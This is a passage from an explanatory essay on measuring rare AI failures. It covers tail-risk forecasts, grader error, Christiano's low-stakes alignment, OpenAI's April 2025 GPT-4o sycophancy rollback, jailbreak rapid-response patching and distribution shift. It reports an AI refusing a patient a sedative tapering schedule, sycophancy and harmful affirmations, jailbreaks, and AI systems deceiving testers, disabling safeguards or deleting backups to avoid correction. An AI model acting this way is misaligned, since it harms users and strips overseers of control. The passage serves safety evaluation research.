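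The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities, though, so the absolute differences were small. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, where the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

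The forecasts depend on the line staying straight beyond the tested range and on the test including the kinds of request that cause the worst failures in real use. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of requests, but nobody has checked that. They also did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

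Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts labelled "toxic" that users had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050. Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But this trains the model on its own test, so somebody would have to check the result with a method not used in the training.

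*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts on 7,725 harmful requests. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of them to the test and 70% to stand for deployment. But the set consists of 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, so a random split would put paraphrases of nearly every request on both sides. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about new kinds of requests.

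Other researchers use importance sampling, which means drawing answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the alteration. If the alteration makes a certain failure 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the altered model may seldom produce some failure that the original does produce. When one does appear, it gets such a large weight that the estimate becomes unstable. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

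Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work in stages instead. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate more prompts like them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, six stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But the prompts are strings of word fragments picked by a mathematical procedure, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are not estimates of what happens in real use. These probabilities can help a developer compare two models, but they can't show that either meets a failure target.

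These methods are more useful for deciding to delay a release than for approving one. A forecast that the worst request in a million will probably succeed is a good reason to delay. A reassuring forecast relies on extending a trend line further than anyone has checked, and if it underestimates the risk, an unsafe model could be released.

### Tests needed for common targets

The table below gives the number of tests needed for 95% confidence. Its figures assume that the tester draws inputs independently and at random from the same mix as real use. Paraphrases of one request can be far from independent. If all 25 versions of a request succeed or fail together, the 7,725 requests above count as only 309 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run rises from about 1 in 2,600 to about 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows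 that when tests may be dependent, a cautious assessor with little other evidence may even lose confidence that a system meets its target as clean runs accumulate, because those runs also fit a system that is slightly too unreliable and tends to repeat its successes.

The figures also assume that the system stays the same throughout. A developer who retrains the model has to start again, or argue that the old results are good prior evidence about the new version. Finally, the figures assume that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, a clean run has to be twice as long.

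| Failure target | Clean tests needed | Tests needed if one fails | Failures a day at the target, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 uses | 299 | 473 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 uses | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million uses | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion uses | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion | 1 |
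| 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours (342,000 years for one unit) | about 4.7 billion hours (541,000 years for one unit) | not applicable |

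## Whether failures can be seen and counted

To count failures, someone first has to decide which outputs are failures. Developers can't pay people to read millions of answers, so a program or another language model usually does the grading. These graders miss some failures and flag some good answers. When real failures are rare, even a low error rate can make the count useless.

### How a grader's mistakes distort the count

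A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the grader will flag a share q of all outputs:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses, and its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 outputs there are 100 failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 acceptable outputs, which adds 999 false alarms. The observed failure rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false. Even a perfect system would almost certainly be flagged at least once in 2,995 tests, because this grader would raise about 30 false alarms.

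A tester who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives 0.00089/0.89, which is the true rate of 0.1%, but this works only if the tester knows the specificity very precisely. If it is really 98.9% and the tester believes it is 99%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it is really 99.1%, the corrected rate is below zero. To know the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, testers would have to check about 38,000 acceptable outputs by hand. They would also find about 38 real failures while doing so, and could then estimate the failure rate without the grader.

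The correction works better when failures are common. Lee and colleagues show that it can give a more precise estimate than the same amount of human grading if the grader is accurate and the answers are a fairly even mix of good and bad. None of the seven graders they checked was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. In one of their examples, about 200 human labels narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, which may be precise enough to compare two chatbots but not to check a target of 0.1%.

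A poor grader can still save work as a first screen. If people check all 1,089 flags in the example, they can throw out the false alarms and keep the 90 real failures. The ten failures the grader missed remain among the 98,911 outputs it passed.

### Failures that are hard to see

How many failures a grader misses depends on the kind of failure. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, but a wrong diagnosis may look fine to a patient even when it is obvious to a specialist.

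Harm is harder to see when it comes from something an answer leaves out. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has ten days of a sedative left and can't find a doctor to renew the prescription. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one every time the request appeared to come from a psychiatrist. Across the benchmark, a more detailed evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 answers, 477 of which the main grader had scored as harmless. The detailed evaluation was also done by a language model, so some of the 551 may be mistakes. Two physicians who used the main grader's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames the rules, which treat a refusal as nearly harmless if it refers the patient to help, so a better grader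 would make the same mistake if it followed them.

Other harm is delayed or spread over many uses. A doctor who relies on an AI assistant for years may become worse at diagnosing patients without it, even if all its answers were correct. As with rofecoxib's effect on the heart, researchers could find this harm only by comparing doctors who use the assistant with similar doctors who don't.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, worry that such failures also make the people who are supposed to catch mistakes worse at it. After many good answers, users check less, as Graham's users did with their junk folders. Complaints may then fall even though the system is no safer. They give no figures for how common this is, but it is a good reason not to assume that a user's sensitivity to mistakes is fixed.

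Finally, the work may be too difficult for the reviewers to judge. If no available reviewer can tell a sound security design from a subtly broken one, nobody can measure how many broken designs the reviewers approve, because that requires knowing which designs are broken. Sometimes there is an easier check, such as having a computer verify a proof written in a formal language or comparing a forecast with what happened. Without such a check, a low count of failures is weak evidence of safety.

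### Tests that pass code and experts who reject it

Automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same code, so software is a good place to compare them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI model writes a fix, and an automatic grader runs tests on it. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

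Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of these, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with about 35 points before it, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

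The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style and others because they damaged other code or didn't solve the problem, so the result doesn't show that half of the passing fixes were broken. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to revise their work. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code. The study is strong evidence that the tests set a lower standard than the maintainers do, but the number of dangerous failures among the passing fixes could be much smaller than the gap.

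Automatic graders can also be too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts by AI agents to carry out computer tasks that benchmarks had scored as failures. In 10.7% of cases the agent had succeeded. In another 4.7% the task was broken, as when it required the battery level of a machine that had no battery. The paper didn't review any recorded successes, so it couldn't estimate how many failures the graders had missed.

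Three other projects compared automatic and human verdicts on both passes and failures. *BIABench* (2026) tests agents on analysing biological images, *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests their use of online tools, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests answers to questions about statutes. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark | Failures the grader missed | Acceptable work it flagged | Flags that were false |
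|---|---|---|---|
| *BIABench* | 27% | 7% | 21% |
| *DynamicMCPBench* | 10% | 32% | 50% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 3% | 15% | 28% |

In all three, people judged about a quarter of the work to be a failure. If the same graders screened a system that failed once in 1,000 uses, about 99% or more of their flags would be false. Testers also can't assume that graders are generally too strict or too lenient. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four language models as judges of human rights violations. Three missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged harmless answers, and the fourth did the opposite.

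### A language model that grades medical advice

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested language models as graders of medical answers. Afrasyab, a physician whose company paid for the study, wanted to know whether chatbots would give fewer overconfident diagnoses if a prompt told them to list missing evidence first. Four chatbots each answered 300 cases with and without this prompt.

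When GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers, the share rated unsafe fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.6 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers by the same rules, the share fell by only 13.1 points. Across all the answers that both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times.

Three doctors then rated 120 of the answers without seeing either model's verdicts. By majority vote, they found 6.7% unsafe, whereas GPT-5.4-nano had flagged 44%. The sample had too few unsafe answers to estimate how often the grader missed them, so Afrasyab collected 72 more from situations likely to produce unsafe answers, again without looking at the graders' verdicts. The doctors could judge 66 of these and found six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged all six, along with 45% of the safe ones. With only six unsafe answers,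 its true sensitivity could be as low as 61%.

These error rates can't simply go into the correction formula. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%, the 49.3% of answers flagged under the ordinary prompt becomes a true rate of about 8%, but the 24.7% flagged under the new prompt becomes an impossible minus 37%. GPT-5.4-nano must have had a lower false-alarm rate on those answers than on the doctors' sample. A grader's error rates can therefore change with the answers it grades, even when the rules stay the same.

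If a grader judges one model's answers more accurately than another's, a comparison between the two models can be reversed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that two graders showed a large difference of this kind on a set of biology questions. A tester who corrected both models' scores with the same error rates could confidently rank the less accurate model higher. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it magnifies the effect of using the wrong error rates more when the grader is worse.

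Other language models have done better as graders. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians each rated 90 simulated conversations, most of them with a user at some risk of suicide. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the grader agreed with their consensus at 0.81. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), a grader matched the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of 79 answers, more often than the physicians matched each other. Language models can evidently apply some experts' rules about as consistently as the experts do. But rules that are applied consistently can still miss the failures that matter, as Gringras's refusals show.

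### Finding what the grader missed

In a random audit, experts check a sample of outputs that includes ones the grader passed. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person rechecked 300 outputs from a grader that looked for sensitive diagnoses in generated text. The grader had missed none, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false, mostly because it had inferred a disease from symptoms alone. This finding led to a check of all 1,084 positive verdicts of that type on generated text, and 890 were reversed.

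However, small audits give only rough estimates. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers checked 58 verdicts and rated 69% correct, with a 95% range of 53% to 83%. Audits are also a poor way to find rare misses. In the example above, an auditor would have to read nearly 10,000 passed outputs for each missed failure. Building a test can also take a lot of expert time. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) reports that one test of financial spreadsheets, including its tasks, scoring rules and grader, took about 2,095 hours to build, roughly a year for one person.

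At a failure rate of 0.1%, an auditor would have to read about 100,000 outputs to find 100 natural failures. Testers can avoid this search by planting known failures among ordinary outputs and counting how many the grader flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, it probably catches between 83% and 94% of errors of that kind. Testers should also plant good work, as METR did with the human-written fixes, because a grader that flags everything would catch every planted error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) pairs each faulty answer with a matching clean one and subtracts the false alarm rate from the catch rate.

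Planting errors in a model's answers can show which errors graders miss, which ordinary grading cannot do. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), researchers made a medical model leave signs of disease out of its answers. Two physicians and an automatic grader flagged almost none of these answers. If the omissions had arisen naturally, the same review would have counted almost all of the answers as successes.

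This method is limited because people can plant only the errors they think of. Natural failures that have already escaped review are probably harder to spot than planted ones, especially if the model's training has rewarded it for pleasing the grader. Testers also have to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many failures they both missed. Suppose Anna finds 40 failures and Ben finds 30, including 24 of Anna's. Ben has caught 60% of the failures Anna found. If he also caught 60% of all failures, the total is 30/0.6, or 50. Together they have found 46, so they both missed about four. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

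This takes twice as much expert time, and it works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If there are another 50 failures that neither Anna nor Ben can recognise, their counts and the estimate of four stay the same. Two automatic graders may well miss the same failures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares graders of two designs and concludes that they make mistakes in the same places. Reviewers with different training, such as a programmer and a security specialist, are a safer choice.

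After release, developers can also collect incident reports from users. One good report can prove that a kind of failure exists, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often it happens, because somebody has to notice the failure, connect it to the AI system and report it. If people notice half of all failures, connect half of those to the system and report a tenth of those, developers receive reports of only one failure in 40.

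Developers also have to decide what counts as an incident. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method, not yet validated, for evaluating AI systems. Srivastava points out that a failure may harm no one because another control stops it, and that a system can do harm even when it works as intended. A register that records only failures or only injuries would therefore miss some of these events. Srivastava wants developers to disclose underreporting and to test independently whether their monitoring works.

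A developer could estimate how many failures go unreported by auditing a random sample of its usage logs and comparing the estimated total with the number users reported over the same period. If the estimate is 400 failures and users reported ten, the reports understate the problem by a factor of about 40. The comparison covers only failures that an auditor can recognise in the logs.

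## Whether harm can be corrected in time

Developers can usually fix a failure once they notice it. If each failure does little harm and the fix comes quickly, they can learn about many faults from real use and don't have to find them all beforehand. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano set out a precise version of this idea for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

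### The low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. An assistant that drafts letters for a person to check comes close to this. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources, because either would prevent people from correcting the system through retraining.

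Distribution shift, a change in the inputs a system receives, normally worries anyone who relies on tests. In the low-stakes setting, a developer can wait for the change to happen and then retrain the system on the new inputs. The system does badly until retraining restores its performance, but the total harm is small because each bad decision does little harm.

Christiano measures this cost by comparing the system with an aligned one that decides well every time. Researchers call the shortfall regret. Let T be the number of decisions, and let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if all later decisions are good. Let k be the delay in retraining, counted in decisions, so that by decision t + k the system has learned from everything up to decision t. The goal is

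total regret ≤ C × ρ × k × √T

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on T.

We can derive this by replacing the aligned system's decisions with the real system's one at a time, starting with the first. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the regret, and the total regret is the sum of these additions. Theorems about online learning, in which a system learns from data as they arrive, show that under certain conditions this sum grows in proportion to √T rather than T, so the average regret per decision shrinks as the system stays in use.

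With C equal to 1, a delay of 100 decisions and a maximum cost of $1 per decision, the limit after a million decisions is $100,000, an average of ten cents per decision. After 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the limit after 100 million decisions would be $1 quadrillion, which is too high to be reassuring. Christiano says the limit is meaningful only when ρ × k, the damage the system could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

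The theorems apply only to convex problems, in which training can't get stuck at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. Neural network training isn't convex. Christiano concedes this but expects something similar to hold in practice, partly because a weakness in the training method would limit the aligned system too. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this.

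The argument also assumes that the developer can score each decision correctly, and Christiano thinks the main remaining difficulty is finding a good enough way to score them. If graders overlook harmful refusals, as they did in Gringras's medical benchmark, retraining on their scores will not remove those refusals, even if each one does little harm.

Christiano uses the low-stakes assumption to simplify the problem, not to describe the world. He divides alignment roughly into a low-stakes part and preventing catastrophes, and starts with the low-stakes part because he knows how to define it.

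### How much harm happens before a correction

For a particular product, a simpler formula gives a first estimate:

expected harm before correction = uses per day × failure rate × cost per failure × response time

The response time is the number of days from the first failure to a working correction, including the time it takes to notice the failure. The table compares two products that each have a million uses a day and a response time of four days.

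| | Frequent, cheap failures | Rare, catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Cost per failure | $50 | $1 billion |
| Failures expected in four days | 400 | 0.004 |
| Expected harm in four days | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Average wait for the first failure | 14 minutes | 1,000 days |

The developer whose product fails cheaply soon has hundreds of failures to study. Even if it hears about only one failure in 40, it should get the first report within about ten hours. A loss of $20,000 is an acceptable price for this information if the product is valuable and the developer compensates the people harmed.

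The average loss of $4 million is misleading when failures are catastrophic, because in any four days there is a 99.6% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 0.4% chance of losing $1 billion or more. The developer will almost certainly have no failure to learn from in that time. If it waits for a failure to reveal the flaw, it will have lost $1 billion before the four days begin, and it can expect to lose another $4 million before it corrects the flaw.

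A faster response therefore does little to reduce losses from the second product. Halving the response time saves $10,000 of the $20,000 loss from the first product, but only $2 million of the roughly $1,004 million loss from the second. To make the second product safe, the developer has to prevent the first failure or limit what it can cost.

The formula adds up the losses from each failure separately, so its estimate will be too low if failures make one another worse. This could happen if many hospitals lost the same system on the same day and couldn't take one another's patients.

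### Staged rollout, rollback and patches

In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and extends it to others only if nothing goes wrong. If 1% of users get the product with cheap failures, they use it 10,000 times a day and it fails about once a day. After three days, there is a 95% chance that it has failed at least once. If the developer notices the problem then and takes four more days to fix it, the failures cost about $350 on average instead of $20,000.

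The small group also produces evidence more slowly. With all users, reaching the same 95% chance would take about 43 minutes. For the product with catastrophic failures, the average wait for a failure at the 1% stage would be about 274 years, so a developer would almost certainly move on to the next stage before learning about the flaw.

Rollback means returning users to the previous version. A developer can automate it with a program that tracks a measurement, such as the share of answers that users report, and switches versions when the measurement passes a limit. This doesn't require knowing what caused the problem. However, the program misses problems that don't affect the measurement, and rollback doesn't help if the previous version had the same fault.

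A patch changes the current version to stop a known failure. It can fix faults that older versions also had while keeping the improvements that came with an update. But a patch can introduce new faults, so the developer should repeat its earlier tests. As developers fix faults, the remaining ones tend to take longer to appear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the week after releasing the update, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

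OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on stored sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and keep others on the old one, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

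None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

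OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up votes from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up votes, so they were poorly suited to detecting that the model had learned to please people too much.

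The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The first correction came a little over three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five.

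Most of that time went on noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so faster rollback software would have saved at most a day. An automatic rollback based on users' votes might not have started at all. Once people recognised the problem, though, they could correct it without knowing exactly what had caused it. OpenAI was still investigating the cause after it had restored the old version.

It is harder to say whether the stakes were low. The first account says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if the update had seriously harmed one in a million users, it would have harmed 500 people. Neither account estimates the real number. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. A rollback can't undo the effect of such a reply on someone who is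 actually ill.

Going back to the old model removed only the faults the update had added. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses reports that ChatGPT had reinforced people's delusions, and says this had been happening for some time before the update made it much worse.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes should help with sycophancy, but the next failure may again be one that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything.

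### Patching a filter after one successful attack

Developers may also be able to correct misuse filters quickly. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give harmful help that it was trained to refuse. Because no known defence stopped every jailbreak, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new ones and block each type soon after it appears.

The experiment used six types of jailbreak and three models from 2023 and 2024, each protected by a smaller model that screened requests. For each type, the researchers gave the defence one successful example. Another language model then tried up to 1,000 times to write similar attacks, and the researchers trained the screening model on the results along with harmless requests.

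This cut the success rate of the six attack types by 99.6%, and that of variants new to the defence by 93.6%. Without the generated examples, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded after training, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all of them. The screening model refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

These figures show how well a patch can work but not how quickly a developer would make one. Peng and colleagues assumed that somebody could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had sent its answer, and they didn't measure how long this would take. Their unseen variants were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers might study the patching method and design attacks around it. They raise this possibility but leave it to further research.

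The models in the study are now out of date, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. Quick patches are still useful because the AI Security Institute has got past the safeguards on every system it has tested. The paper's warning about when patches are not enough is also still useful. They work best when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to do harm, or reveals the jailbreak by trying it on something trivial first, but they come too late if a single answer can cause great harm.

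### Harm that continues or can't be undone

All these methods require the developer to control the copies in use, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model's weights. The developer can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the fault have a reason to keep the old one. For uncorrected copies, the response time in the formula is as long as anyone keeps using them.

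The harm to each user can also be too small for anyone to report. A fault that costs users one cent per use, at a million uses a day, does $10,000 of harm daily, twice as much as the $50 failures in the table. Probably nobody would complain, and if the developer took five years to discover the fault, the total would be about $18 million.

Christiano describes a more serious version of this problem. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Every decision by an AI system would be low-stakes and each step could be reversed, but the situation could still deteriorate badly if people didn't understand the steps well enough to know which ones to reverse.

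A system also becomes harder to roll back as people come to depend on it. A hospital that has used a diagnostic system for years may no longer have enough staff who can work without it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano discussed an extreme case in which people have handed over an enormous amount of work to AI systems. People would then have no alternative to the systems, and the systems could stop them from going back.

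Finally, a failure may disable the means of correction. A faulty update to a monitoring program could stop it from raising alarms, and an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) could delete the backups needed to undo its mistakes. A capable system might also disable such safeguards deliberately to avoid being changed. One such failure can turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one, because the harm from every later failure then depends on whether people can regain control.

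### Wentworth's argument and the replies to it

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people concerned about human extinction should concentrate on cases like these. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth reasons that if this process works for AI, people will probably fix the dangerous problems, so most scenarios in which AI kills everyone must be ones in which the process fails.

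He mentions two well-known ways for testing and correction to fail. AI systems might suddenly become so much more capable that the first powerful one has to be safe from the start, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. He thinks some simpler causes of failure are more robust.

One difficulty is that people reward the absence of visible problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors, but they also write programs that fail silently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Wentworth thinks this has the same effect, removing problems that raters notice and favouring answers whose problems they miss.

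People may not know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Harm can also take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a test would have needed to run for decades on a large scale to reveal what it did to people.

Wentworth also borrows an example from Christiano. By trial and error, a system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because Bob's vote is easy to check. It can't learn this way to help Bob decide whether to vote for her, because nobody can quickly check whether the decision was good for him.

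The GPT-4o update is a partial example of what Wentworth fears, since training on users' votes helped make the model flatter people, and tests based on users' votes missed the problem. But people outside the tests noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI removed it. Wentworth's argument is about problems that would stay hidden much longer. It gives a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show how common they are.

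The best reply is Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), although he was answering a different writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that a failure would be irreversible, but he denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small models of the feared failures, including deception, and find out which methods prevent them.

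He also concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not that much harder as a scientific question.

Max Harms replied to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He asks whether very careful people could start with a fairly capable AI system that mostly accepts correction and improve it until it accepts correction reliably. He thinks they would probably fail, but that nobody can know this in advance. He roughly guesses that the chance of disaster is about 25% from a jump in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal, and arrives at an overall chance of success of about 11%. He describes this as thinking out loud, and the 11% figure assumes that the three dangers are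 independent.

Wentworth answered that training can select for answers that look as if a model has searched its own mind for problems, but can't select for the search itself. Harms had argued that repeated and varied tests still provide some evidence. Wentworth thinks that in practice people who rely on such indirect evidence often misunderstand what they are measuring, and may not even update their beliefs in the right direction. That claim goes too far as a general rule, because in the rofecoxib and GPT-4o cases, people corrected a mistaken belief with better observations. But it is more convincing for a system that can predict what its testers want to see.

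Even an easy problem can be fatal if nobody gets a second attempt. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* illustrates this with Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769, which had no brakes and allegedly hit a wall. Earlier steam engines pumped water, so they had never needed brakes. A later inventor could easily add them, but only because the crash left people alive to do it.

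The same essay quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and is more hopeful. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away behavioural problems that are easy to detect. One reader objected that developers will build many slightly weaker systems before the first one that could be catastrophic, and that the possibility of a new fault at each step doesn't mean one is likely. This objection is fair, and it means the steam vehicle is a poor guide to the probability of disaster. But developers can find a fault in the weaker systems only if those systems are already capable of the behaviour that would be dangerous in the stronger one.

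## Whether the test resembles real use

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, a developer can wait for the inputs to change, watch the system fail and then retrain it. A developer who can't accept those failures has to find out beforehand whether the test resembles real use. If it doesn't, even millions of tests without a failure may be weak evidence of the failure rate in use.

Distribution shift includes changes over time as well as any difference between the mix of inputs in a test (the test distribution) and the mix the system receives in use (the deployment distribution).

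### Inputs, base rates and right answers

The inputs a system receives in real use can differ from the test inputs, even when the right response to each input stays the same. For example, a developer might test a chatbot mostly on English requests when half of its users write in other languages.

Base rates, or how common each right answer is, can also change. Suppose a screening tool flags 60% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. In a hospital where 7% of patients have the disease, 31% of the flags are correct, but that falls to 11% in a hospital where 2% have it, even though the tool is the same and the disease looks the same.

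Finally, the right answers can change. A tax assistant that did well on last year's test will give wrong answers after the government changes the tax rates, even if people ask the same questions.

Real shifts often combine these changes, but separating them helps because the remedies differ. If only the inputs or base rates have changed, a tester may be able to correct the old results with arithmetic. If the right answers have changed, someone has to grade the answers again because the old grades are wrong.

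### Reweighting a test

Suppose the chatbot's test contained 9,000 English requests, with 9 failures, and 1,000 requests in other languages, with 10 failures. The overall failure rate was 0.19%. To estimate the rate in use, the tester weights each kind of request by how common it is there:

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of (share of use × failure rate in the test)

If half of the real requests are in other languages, this gives 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1%, or 0.55%, nearly three times the test's figure. The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on only 1,000 requests. It is about as precise as one from 2,200 requests with the same mix of languages as real use.

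Reweighting assumes that, for each kind of request, the system fails as often in use as it does in the test. This could be wrong if the other language in the test was always French and real users write in Hindi.

The method does not work for kinds of input that the test never contained. If 5% of real requests are transcripts of speech and the test had none, the tester has no failure rate for transcripts to weight. The chatbot might handle all the transcripts well or fail on every one, so its overall failure rate could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 5.5%. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that every kind of input in use has some chance of appearing in the data.

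To narrow the range, the tester has to collect some transcripts or find a good reason to think that the chatbot treats transcripts like typed text. Understanding the mechanism could provide that reason, or it could give reason to think the chatbot treats them differently, just as it did for the effects of d-limonene in rats and humans.

### A clean test with a 5% failure rate

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly random testing can mislead when the condition that triggers failures is rare in the test but common in use. For example, someone who lives where it often snows might buy a driverless car whose test data include very little snow.

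Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the triggering condition, δ the share of real inputs that contain it, and m the number of random tests. The chance that the test meets the condition at least once is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

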